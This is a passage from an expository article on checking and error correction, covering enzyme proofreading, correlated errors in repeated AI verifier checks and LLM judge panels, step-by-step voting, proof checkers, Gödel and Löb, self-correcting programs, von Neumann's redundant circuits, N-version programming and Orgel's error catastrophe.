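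They also found a simpler change, which they call a "free lunch", that improves everything at once. The enzyme could make it harder for only the right molecules to leave through the discard exit. In the model at the start of this section, suppose that k is 1 per second, right molecules leave at 0.1 per second and wrong ones still leave at 100 per second. Accuracy then improves 92-fold, with 1.1 driven steps per right product. Before the change, it improved 50.5-fold, with two steps per right product.

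This is consistent with the minimum that Yu and colleagues calculated. They assume that ratios such as the one between the two discard rates stay fixed, because a mutation that changes an enzyme's shape may affect right and wrong molecules equally. The change described here raises that ratio from 100 to 1,000. The disagreement is about which changes evolution can make to an enzyme, and these may differ from one enzyme to another.

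Yang and Dill's results suggest that, for both the T7 polymerase and the ribosome, making it still harder for right molecules to leave would bring almost no further benefit. Evolution seems to have already made most of the improvement available without a trade-off.

### The cost that remains

Copying with fewer errors than 1 in d always requires a source of free energy, even if the enzyme uses no extra fuel. In *Proofreading through spatial gradients*, for example, the enzyme picks up molecules where they are plentiful and has to carry them to another part of the cell before they can react. Wrong molecules are more likely to fall off on the way. The cell has to use energy to keep the molecules concentrated in one place, because the enzyme keeps spreading them out. The paper calculates the minimum power this takes.

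For enzymes that use fuel, Ehrenberg and Blomberg give the minimum that each fuel molecule must supply. If γ is the factor by which the cell keeps the fuel above equilibrium with its breakdown products, then:

ratio of right to wrong products < d × γ

The limit exists because molecules can also enter through the discard exit. Once wrong molecules on the enzyme are rare enough, as many of them enter through this exit as leave, and further proofreading has no effect. With d = 100, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 requires γ to be more than 100, or about 11 kJ/mol at 25 °C. Ehrenberg and Blomberg estimate that γ is about 10 billion for the ATP reaction that charges transfer RNA, or about 57 kJ/mol. Cells therefore have far more energy per fuel molecule than this limit requires, and the number of fuel molecules they use usually matters more.

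That number cannot fall to the minimum of one driven step per product, because every test with a finite d discards some right molecules. In the model at the start of this section, with d = 100, an enzyme that achieves a 91-fold improvement loses 91% of the right molecules if it uses one stage and 17% if it uses two. Even with an unlimited number of stages, it would lose about 4.5%, though a higher d would reduce this loss.

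## What does each further check buy an AI system, and at what price?

When a cell repeats a test that favours right molecules 100 to 1, the second test can remove almost as large a share of the errors as the first. An AI system gets the same return from repeated checks if each check makes its mistakes independently of the others. Suppose the system returns an answer only when k checks have all accepted it. A right answer passes them all with probability βᵏ and a wrong one with probability αᵏ, so the formula for a single check becomes:

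odds after k acceptances = odds before × (β/α)ᵏ

The table applies this to the verifier from the first section's worked example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The generator has a 50% chance of being right on every problem and tries again after each rejection.

| Checks | Accepted answers that are right | Right answers rejected | Attempts per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
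| 1 | 75% | 10% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 90% | 19% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 27% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 41% | 3.4 |

If the checks are independent, each one triples the odds that an accepted answer is right, so failures fall exponentially with the number of checks. But a model that accepts a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake itself will probably accept it again, so its checks are not independent.

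### Why later checks catch less

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens if α varies between wrong answers. The checks of any one answer are still independent, like repeated tosses of a biased coin, but the bias differs between wrong answers.

Suppose 75 of 100 wrong answers contain obvious errors, which each check accepts 10% of the time, and the other 25 contain subtle errors, which each check accepts 90% of the time. On average, the first check accepts 30 of the 100, so α is 0.3 as before. Of those 30, 22.5 contain subtle errors, so the second check accepts 21 of the 30, whereas an independent check would accept only 9. The third check accepts 87% of the 21.

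In general, let mₖ be the average of αᵏ over all wrong answers, which is the share of them that pass k checks. If the checks accept every right answer, as Han assumes at first, then:

odds after k acceptances = odds before / mₖ

share of surviving errors that the next check accepts = mₖ₊₁ / mₖ

The second quantity rises with every check. Each error has its own α, and k checks multiply its weight by αᵏ, so the errors that remain are increasingly those with the highest α, which the verifier is most likely to accept.

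Han measures how strongly the checks share errors by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer:

correlation = variance of α / (average α × (1 − average α))

The correlation is 0 if every wrong answer has the same α, and 1 if the verifier always catches some errors and never catches the others. In Han's main example, half of the answers are right before checking, and the average α and the correlation are both 0.3. The last column of the table follows from Han's distribution of α.

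| Checks | Failure rate, independent errors | Failure rate, shared errors | Remaining wrong answers that the latest check accepts, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 86% |

The first check is worth the same whether errors are independent or shared, so testing one check cannot reveal which they are. If they are shared, someone who assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate 20-fold after five checks and about 3,000-fold after ten. It would then take about 37 checks to reach the 0.24% failure rate that five independent checks achieve.

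Failures fall only as a power of k, the number of checks, because the verifier almost always accepts some errors. An error that it accepts with probability 1 − s survives k checks with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, or roughly e^(−ks), which is close to zero unless s is about 1/k or smaller. In Han's distribution, the share of errors with s below a small value x is proportional to xᵇ, where b is about 1.63, so the number of surviving errors falls as 1/kᵇ. Doubling the number of checks eventually divides failures by about 3, whereas going from five checks to ten would divide them by about 400 if errors were independent.

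Errors that the verifier never catches also limit how much further checks can help. If 10% of wrong answers pass every time, no number of checks can raise the odds that an accepted answer is right more than tenfold. If half of the answers were right to begin with, at most 91% of the accepted ones will be right.

That ceiling is hard to measure. Han simulated one verifier that accepted a fixed 10% of wrong answers on every check and another that accepted those same answers with probability 0.97 on each check. The second has no ceiling below 100%, but with five verdicts per answer, the two sets of records looked almost identical, and it took about 50 to tell them apart. The correlation is much easier to estimate. With only two verdicts on each of 4,000 simulated wrong answers, Han's method gave 0.27 when the true value was 0.30.

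### How extra checks can do harm

A real verifier also rejects right answers, and it may reject some kinds much more often than others, such as correct code in an unusual style. In Han's second example, the wrong answers are the same as before, but the verifier accepts right answers 67% of the time on average, though the rate varies between answers. One check raises the share of right answers from 50% to 69%, and five checks raise it to 78.7%. The share then falls to 75.1% after ten checks and 62.3% after twenty.

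This happens because the checks select among right answers as well as wrong ones. In this example, a fair number of wrong answers pass almost every time, but few right ones do. The sixth check accepts about 78% of the remaining wrong answers but only 76% of the remaining right ones, so it lowers the odds that an accepted answer is right. By then the system has rejected 82% of the right answers it produced. A likelihood ratio above 1 guarantees that the first check helps, but not that later checks do.

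Han suggests that a system that can retry loses only time when it rejects a right answer. But the formula still gives the odds for whichever answer the system finally accepts, so retrying would not prevent the decline.

Han tested the theory only on simulated verdicts and knows of no one who has measured this correlation for a real generator and verifier. The 64.5% blind spot that Han cites as evidence of shared errors comes from errors that Tsui planted. The exact figures in the tables are therefore only illustrative, but the argument about surviving errors holds as long as some errors are harder to catch than others.

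### Nine judges with two votes between them

Related measurements suggest that a correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. Developers often use a panel of language models as judges and take the majority verdict, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct.

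The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 2.18. The first five already give 1.96, and adding more similar judges could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers.

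Unanimity among the nine models was also weaker evidence than unanimity among independent judges would have been. The models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, so they were right 90.9% of the time when they agreed, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Some of this may reflect the task, since people often disagree about what a sentence implies, and nine models could share a reasonable interpretation that most of the 100 people did not choose. But the panel was also worth only two votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. These experiments measure majority votes on short questions, whereas Han's model requires every check to accept, so the correlation of 0.39 does not apply directly to his tables.

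A checker that isn't a language model can also make clustered errors. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) studied programs that compare a model's mathematical answers with an answer key. Such a program may reject a right answer because it cannot parse the notation. Over eight answers to the same question, one program's errors had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The errors clustered strongly for square roots and intervals but hardly at all for units. Some of the correlation may reflect how hard each question is. But if the notation causes the errors, trying again will not help a model whose right answers all take the form the program rejects.

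### Asking a different question

If repeated checks share their errors, changing the question may help more than repeating it. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at computer tasks. When it judged each pair once, it gave the successful attempt the higher score in 74.7% of cases. Averaging 16 judgements raised this to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, although each alone gave 75% to 76%.

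Accuracy can also improve without extra judgements. A model that writes down a score of 14 out of 20 may have given 13 and 15 almost the same probability. Averaging the 20 possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, about the level that 16 repeated judgements reached.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) splits verification into two steps. In the first, a prompt has the model search the whole proof for possible errors, then search smaller and smaller pieces of it. The second step uses another prompt to check, one at a time, whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects the proof if the second step confirms any of them.

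The researchers set each method's threshold so that it rejected at most 5% of correct solutions to a set of university competition problems. In the voting method, the model gpt-oss-120b judged each solution repeatedly, and the solution was rejected if the share of verdicts against it reached the threshold. This caught 38% of wrong solutions, and more votes improved the result little. The two-step method caught 70% with the same model, and 90% after the researchers trained the model that judges the suspected errors.

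These percentages matter most when a person has to read whatever passes. In the notation used here, the number of solutions an expert reads for each right one is:

reviews per right solution = 1 + (1 − p)α / (pβ)

If only 1 in 100 candidate solutions is right and nothing checks them first, an expert reads 100 to find a correct one. At the rates above, voting reduces that to about 65, the two-step method to about 32, and the trained version to about 12. To set the threshold, a developer needs some solutions that experts have already judged, and the right threshold may differ for new kinds of problem.

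### A million steps without an error

Long tasks need very low error rates. A system that makes one mistake per 1,000 steps will make about 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, and a single mistake may ruin the result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that voting can remove all the mistakes when the steps are small enough.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

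Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and called it separately for each move. The prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt. It made a mistake on the order of once in 1,000 moves.

For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If a model is right with probability p and all its wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case, the chance that the right move wins with a required lead of L votes is:

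1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴸ)

With an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, requiring a two-vote lead leaves about one wrong decision per million moves, so the system would finish the puzzle without an error about 35% of the time. Requiring a three-vote lead leaves one wrong decision per billion moves and raises that chance to 99.9%. In the actual run, the system made no wrong moves.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because each extra vote divides the error rate by about 1,000. A puzzle with 10 disks and 1,023 moves would need a lead of two. The 20-disk puzzle is about 1,000 times as long but needs only one more vote per move. The total number of calls therefore grows as s × ln(s) for s steps. If the votes on each move run at the same time, the delay grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

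This result depends on small steps. If one call had to produce 10,000 moves at the same error rate per move, it would get them all right about once in 22,000 tries, and the cost of the task would rise by roughly that factor. Producing one move at a time also keeps the prompt short, and models are more reliable when the text they work from is shorter.

The votes must also not share too many errors. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong both times. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a correlation of 0.3 would have produced about three shared errors, so a strong correlation is unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a weaker one.

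Some errors did repeat across votes over the full million moves. More moves than expected had two wrong answers in the first two votes, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Long or badly formatted responses often caused these errors. The error rate rose to about 10% once a response passed roughly 700 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The system therefore discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format instead of trying to extract a move from it, which removed many of the repeated errors.

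Voting cannot fix a step where the model's most common answer is wrong, because more votes make that answer more certain to win. The experiment avoided such steps by supplying the strategy, so each call had one clear instruction to carry out. Meyerson and colleagues call this execution, as opposed to insight, which means working out what to do. A short program can also solve the puzzle, so the result is evidence about reliability, not problem-solving ability. The researchers report only early experiments, including multiplying large numbers, on whether a model can break an unfamiliar problem into equally simple steps.

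### Checking during the work or at the end

A mistake early in a solution can make everything after it useless. Checking as the model writes can catch the mistake before the solution is finished. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves that occasional corrections by a perfect verifier limit how far errors build up, but real systems have only imperfect verifiers.

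In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) check a model's algebra while the model writes its solution. A separate program tests whether the two sides of each completed equation have the same value, substituting sample numbers for any variables. If they differ, the system deletes whatever the model has written since the faulty line and adds a note marking the line as wrong. The note includes the two values but not the right answer, and the model continues from there. The system intervenes at most three times per problem.

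| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Extra tokens | Answers with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 7% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 7% | 22% |

Each test took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor while the model kept generating text on its graphics chip. Each correction deleted only 1 to 16 tokens on average, so most of the extra tokens came from the model redoing the faulty step.

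The checks found a faulty equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and the models then recovered in 21% to 51% of those cases. The program cannot detect when a model misreads the problem, chooses a bad strategy or makes a mistake in words. It can also reject an equation that is true only under the problem's assumptions. The system intervened in 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers, although the model got only 38% wrong without checks, so some interventions must have interrupted solutions that would have been correct.

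The experiment compares checked solutions with unchecked ones, so it shows that the algebra checks help but not how much of the gain comes from their timing. A rough calculation suggests that timing affects token use. If the same program had checked Qwen3-30B's finished answers and made the model start again whenever it found a bad equation, just over half of the answers would have needed a second attempt. That would have increased token use by about 50% instead of 6%. The gain in accuracy might also have been different.

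A model's own uncertainty can trigger a check too. In *Reflective Confidence*, Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025) monitored the probabilities that Qwen3-8B gave to its next words and asked it to review its reasoning when its confidence dropped. On the 2025 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, this method scored 83.3% using 18.0 million tokens. A majority vote over 32 solutions scored 70.0% using 16.7 million. Going back one sentence and letting the model try again, without a review, scored 76.7%. The review method's leads over these alternatives are only four and two problems, on one test with one small model, so they are weak evidence.

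Checking every step is not always best. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports that a system checking all its intermediate steps made 64 calls to the verifier and solved 45.0% of a set of mathematics problems. A version that was more selective about what it checked made 54 calls and solved 51.8%.

### Checks against more attempts

Any computation that a system spends on checking could instead produce more answers. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared these two uses of the same budget. If a system writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost measured in solutions is:

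cost = S × (1 + λV)

The trained verifier wrote out its reasoning, so each check took up to twice as many tokens as a solution. Generating a solution and checking it 32 times therefore took up to 65 times as many tokens as generating it alone.

Earlier studies compared checking solutions with taking a majority vote by giving both methods the same number of solutions, which made checking look efficient. With Llama-3.1-8B on 128 competition mathematics problems, the system with checks matched the vote using a quarter as many solutions. But when Singhi and colleagues counted the computation used for checks, the system needed 8 times as much computation as the vote to match it, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%.

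Checking eventually outperformed majority voting, because voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. A good verifier can choose a correct answer that appears too rarely to win a majority vote. Checking helped most on the hardest problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30%. Singhi and colleagues also found that the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution as the budget increases. In the fitted growth curves, the exponent for solutions was 1.5 to 2 times the exponent for checks.

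These results come from a verifier that reasons at length. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a verifier outputting only a score uses far less compute, which leaves more of a limited budget for new solutions. The algebra checks above use even less because they involve no model.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that a model's checks were worth their computation only when a majority vote left room for improvement and the verifier was clearly stronger than the generator and came from another model family. When the vote already picked the right answer in nearly every case where a candidate had it, checking did not help and sometimes made the results significantly worse. In other cases, the verifier did better by answering the question itself, which also took less computation because it didn't have to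 read the candidates.

### What a proof checker can guarantee

Mathematics offers a kind of check that more votes cannot match. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. Lean is a widely used language and checker for such proofs. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 came with a proof in Lean. Elimelech and colleagues note that AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover, two AI systems for mathematics, use formal checking in training and to guide their search for proofs.

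If the checker works correctly and the proof adds no axioms of its own, the checker never accepts a proof that fails to establish the formal statement. One acceptance is therefore enough, regardless of which model wrote the proof, how persuasive its explanation is or how many attempts failed first. Shared errors and the ceiling on repeated checks no longer apply to the reasoning.

Models need this kind of check even for steps they can judge. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models with a proof language much simpler than Lean. Even the best models often wrote proofs with a faulty step that they rejected when shown it on its own. A mechanical checker treats a step the same way wherever it appears.

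Ordinary written proofs lack this protection. Nie and colleagues applied their two-step method to 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, and in each one it found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had missed.

A proof checker requires someone to write every step in a form it can read, and it will reject a sound argument that has a gap or a slip in notation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a checker that tolerates small slips and looks for the first serious error. They found that leading models often had a good plan for a proof even when they could not carry it out exactly, and a strict checker would have rejected those proofs along with the hopeless ones.

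A proof checker also cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version leaves out "greater than 2", Lean will accept a very short proof that the statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. This proof is valid but doesn't settle Goldbach's conjecture.

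Definitions can cause less obvious trouble. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, so a formula can have a value where a mathematician would call it undefined. A theorem may then cover cases its author never intended, or be easier to prove than the original statement.

Majumdar classifies formal proofs as fully verifiable because the problem statement determines which outputs are correct. Translating a problem from ordinary language is different, since whether the formal version is correct also depends on what the person who posed the problem meant. If one model writes both the formal statement and the proof, it may misread the problem the same way in both, and the proof checker will not detect the error. A mathematician who wants to rely on the result can skip the proof, but still has to read the formal statement and check the definitions it uses.

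## Can a system with faulty parts check itself?

A system can correct many of its own errors using parts that sometimes fail, but some kinds of self-verification are impossible. A proof checker is a program, so it may contain mistakes, and so may a second program written to check it. This raises the question of whether anyone should trust a system's judgement of its own work if no part of it is flawless. Mathematicians have exact results on several versions of this question.

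### What Gödel and Löb rule out

In 1900, the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that arithmetic cannot supply this proof itself. His second incompleteness theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements. It applies to every system that meets these conditions:

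- The system is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its opposite.
- A computer program could list its axioms.
- It includes enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs, which it can represent as numbers. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is strong enough.

No such system can prove that it is consistent, but an inconsistent system can, because every statement follows from a contradiction. So if a system that meets the other two conditions proved its own consistency, the proof would show that it was inconsistent.

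Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, extends this result to individual statements. If a system can prove "if this system can prove A, then A is true", it can also prove A. So if the system cannot prove a statement, it also cannot prove that a proof of that statement would be reliable.

The argument uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then A is true".

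1. If the system had a proof of S, it could confirm that S is provable. Together with S itself, this would give a proof of A.
2. The system can carry out that reasoning about itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then A is provable".
3. By assumption, it also proves "if A is provable, then A is true". Combining the two gives "if S is provable, then A is true", which is equivalent to S.
4. The system has now proved S, so by step 1 it can prove A.

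Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is the false statement 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" then amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", meaning the system is consistent. If the system could prove its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1.

Neither theorem prevents a system from checking a particular proof, which takes a finite number of mechanical steps. For any fixed length, a consistent system of this kind can even prove that no proof up to that length ends in a contradiction, by checking them all. But it can't prove this for all lengths at once. If the system is inconsistent, searching through longer and longer proofs will eventually find a contradiction, but a search that hasn't found one doesn't establish that there are none.

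A different system can sometimes prove what the original cannot. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but he used a principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Anyone who doubts that principle has no reason to accept the proof.

The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers everything a system could ever prove, which is much more than most users of a verifier need. They also don't address how often a system makes mistakes, so they don't explain why a language model accepts its own wrong answer to a word problem, and they don't prevent anyone from building a verifier that catches 99% of such answers.

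### A program that corrects its own answers

*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) showed how to get reliable answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs. The method runs the program on other, randomly chosen inputs and works out the answer from the results, because running it again on the same input may give the same wrong answer each time.

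The simplest case is a linear function, meaning one for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). An example is multiplying by 37 and keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Suppose a program P is meant to compute f. To find f(x), the method picks a random number r and calculates:

P(x + r) − P(r)

If both calls return the right value, the result is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x). For x = 5 and r = 60, the program should return 82 for 65 and 99 for 60. The difference is −17, or 84 after adding 101 to bring it back into range. This is correct, because 37 × 5 = 185 and 185 − 101 = 84. The method never runs P on 5, so it doesn't matter whether P gets that input wrong.

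Suppose P is wrong on 5% of inputs. Because r is random, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any of the 101 possible inputs, so each call has a 5% chance of using an input that P gets wrong. The chance that at least one of the two calls is wrong is at most 10%. The method repeats the calculation with a new r each time and takes the most common answer.

| Tries | Calls to P | Highest chance that the majority is wrong |
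|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 6 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.86% |
| 11 | 22 | 0.03% |
| 21 | 42 | 0.00014% |

With 11 tries, the method gives a wrong answer at most about 3 times in 10,000 for any input. Without it, a user who needed one of the bad inputs would get a wrong answer every time. The random choice of r spreads the program's errors evenly over all inputs, and the vote can then remove most of them because the tries are independent. A language model's repeated answers to the same question lack this independence.

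The user also needs to know that P is right on most inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes the full procedure, which tests the program first and corrects it only if it passes. A basic test picks random x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). If this almost always holds, P must agree with some linear function on nearly all inputs.

But the program may be computing the wrong linear function. A program that multiplies by 38 instead of 37 passes this test every time. In this example, one known value is enough to identify the right function, because f(1) = 37 determines all the others. The user can calculate f(1) by the random method and compare the result with 37. Most of the checking can therefore use the program's own outputs, but the user still needs a fact from outside the program to establish which function it should compute.

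The method only works for functions with the right structure. For a quadratic function, the corresponding formula is:

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r)

It calls P three times, so with the same 5% error rate each try could be wrong up to 15% of the time. No such formula is known for deciding whether a court case is real or a medical image shows a tumour. Even for a linear function, the guarantee disappears once P errs on 25% of inputs, because each try could then be wrong half of the time. The way P handles an input must also not depend on earlier calls.

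### Voting when the voters can fail

The self-correcting method assumes that the additions, subtractions and vote counts are error-free. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (given as lectures in 1952, published in 1956), von Neumann asked what happens if every component can fail, including the ones that count votes.

His basic component takes three signals, each on or off, and passes on whichever value at least two of them have. Suppose the three signals should all be the same, each is wrong with probability η, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two are wrong is 3η² − 2η³. The component itself fails with probability ε, in which case it passes on the opposite value. Its output is then wrong with probability:

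η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

A circuit can make three copies of each signal, take the majority value, and repeat. The table shows how the error rate changes if it starts at 10%.

| Failure rate of each voter (ε) | After one vote | After two votes | After three votes | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.03% |
| 8% | 10.4% | 10.5% | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 21.7% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 50% |

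The threshold is ε = 1/6, or about 17%. Below it, the error rate settles slightly above ε if the signals start out right more often than wrong. At or above it, the error rate drifts to 50%, where the output carries no information about the original signal. Even below the threshold, the output is never more reliable than the last voter.

The threshold of 1/6 applies only to voting. A useful circuit also has to combine signals that can differ without any of them being wrong, and the errors in a single such step can add up to as much as ε + 3η. Von Neumann's full construction votes on the inputs before each of these steps. His proof that it works requires ε to be below 0.73%. With a failure rate of 0.41% per component, each output would be wrong at most 2% of the time, no matter how many steps the calculation had.

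Each further layer of the circuit roughly triples the number of components the construction needs, so a calculation 20 layers deep would need about 3.5 billion times as many. Von Neumann called this impractical and designed an alternative that carries each signal on a bundle of many lines. If nearly all the lines are on, the bundle counts as on. Each computing step makes the bundle less uniform, so a set of voters follows to restore it. When 21% of the lines are wrong, one round of voting reduces this to about 12%, if the voters make no errors.

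According to Gács and Reif (1988), this design replaces a circuit of n perfect components with one whose size is proportional to n log n, so the redundancy per part grows much more slowly than the number of parts. Gács (1986) points out that any such machine has to do a lot of work in parallel, because stored information decays unless something keeps repairing it.

Majority voting depends on the errors being independent. If three signals are always wrong together, the vote cannot correct them, and the voter's own failures add more errors. In von Neumann's design, the lines that branch off from one voter all carry the same value, so if one is wrong, they all are. He therefore shuffled the lines between rounds so that the three signals reaching each voter would come from different sources.

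### Programs written by different people

Shuffling works for random hardware faults, but a mistake in a program is present in every copy of it. In the 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system takes a vote among their outputs. The expected benefit depends on the assumption that different people make different mistakes.

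*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on another million tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

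Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some pairs of programs were far from independent. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 that the Virginia program failed. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same test.

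Voting would still have helped. An average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. The published counts imply that in a randomly chosen group of three, at least two programs would fail together on about 37 tests. That is a 19-fold improvement, but if failures had been independent, the number would have been about one.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson describe two programs with this mistake. One failed on 231 tests, including all 37 that the other failed.

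Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved more than one program. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Possibly, compilers and tests also catch the unusual mistakes and leave the ones that many people make. The same kind of selection makes each further check by an AI verifier catch less than the one before.

The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience, so the numbers may not apply to other software. Knight and Leveson say only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

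Testing can show that failures are dependent, but showing that they are independent is much harder. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Confirming that two versions fail together only once in a billion runs would take billions of runs. The question has become practical again because language models write code cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions of a program from one specification.

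### Do errors in proteins multiply?

Cells face a version of the faulty-checker problem in which the machinery also has to build its own replacement. Ribosomes make their own protein components and the enzymes that charge transfer RNA. A faulty ribosome makes more mistakes, and some of those mistakes end up in new ribosomes, which may then be even less accurate. In 1963, the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that errors could multiply this way until the cell died, an outcome known as the *error catastrophe*, and that this might explain ageing.

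A simple equation describes the loop. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, attribute it to Orgel. In slightly different notation, it is:

q′ = q₀ + aq

Here q is the error rate in one generation of proteins and q′ is the rate in the next. The baseline q₀ is the error rate of machinery that contains no errors, and a measures how strongly errors in the old machinery raise the error rate of the new proteins. The table starts from a baseline of one error per 10,000 amino acids and gives later rates in the same unit.

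| a | Next generation | After two generations | After ten generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 171 | No limit |

If a is below 1, the error rate settles at q₀/(1 − a). If a is 1 or more, the rate keeps rising until the equation no longer applies or the cell stops working. Machinery with no perfect parts can therefore maintain itself indefinitely, as long as each generation passes on less error than it contains.

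Orgel first assumed that errors would always build up, but later corrected this, recognising that a could be below 1 and the error rate could settle. There are good reasons to expect a low value. Many errors in a protein have no effect on accuracy, and a badly damaged ribosome may make no proteins at all. The genes also remain intact, so each new ribosome is built from the original instructions. By contrast, a language model that trains on its own accepted answers can learn its errors directly.

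Experiments on bacteria support the correction. *Clonal Selection in Cultured Human Fibroblasts* describes work by Gallant and co-workers, who gave *E. coli* streptomycin, an antibiotic that makes ribosomes misread codons. The error rate rose to 50 times its normal level and then stabilised, whereas in an error catastrophe it would have kept climbing. The bacteria did not die out.

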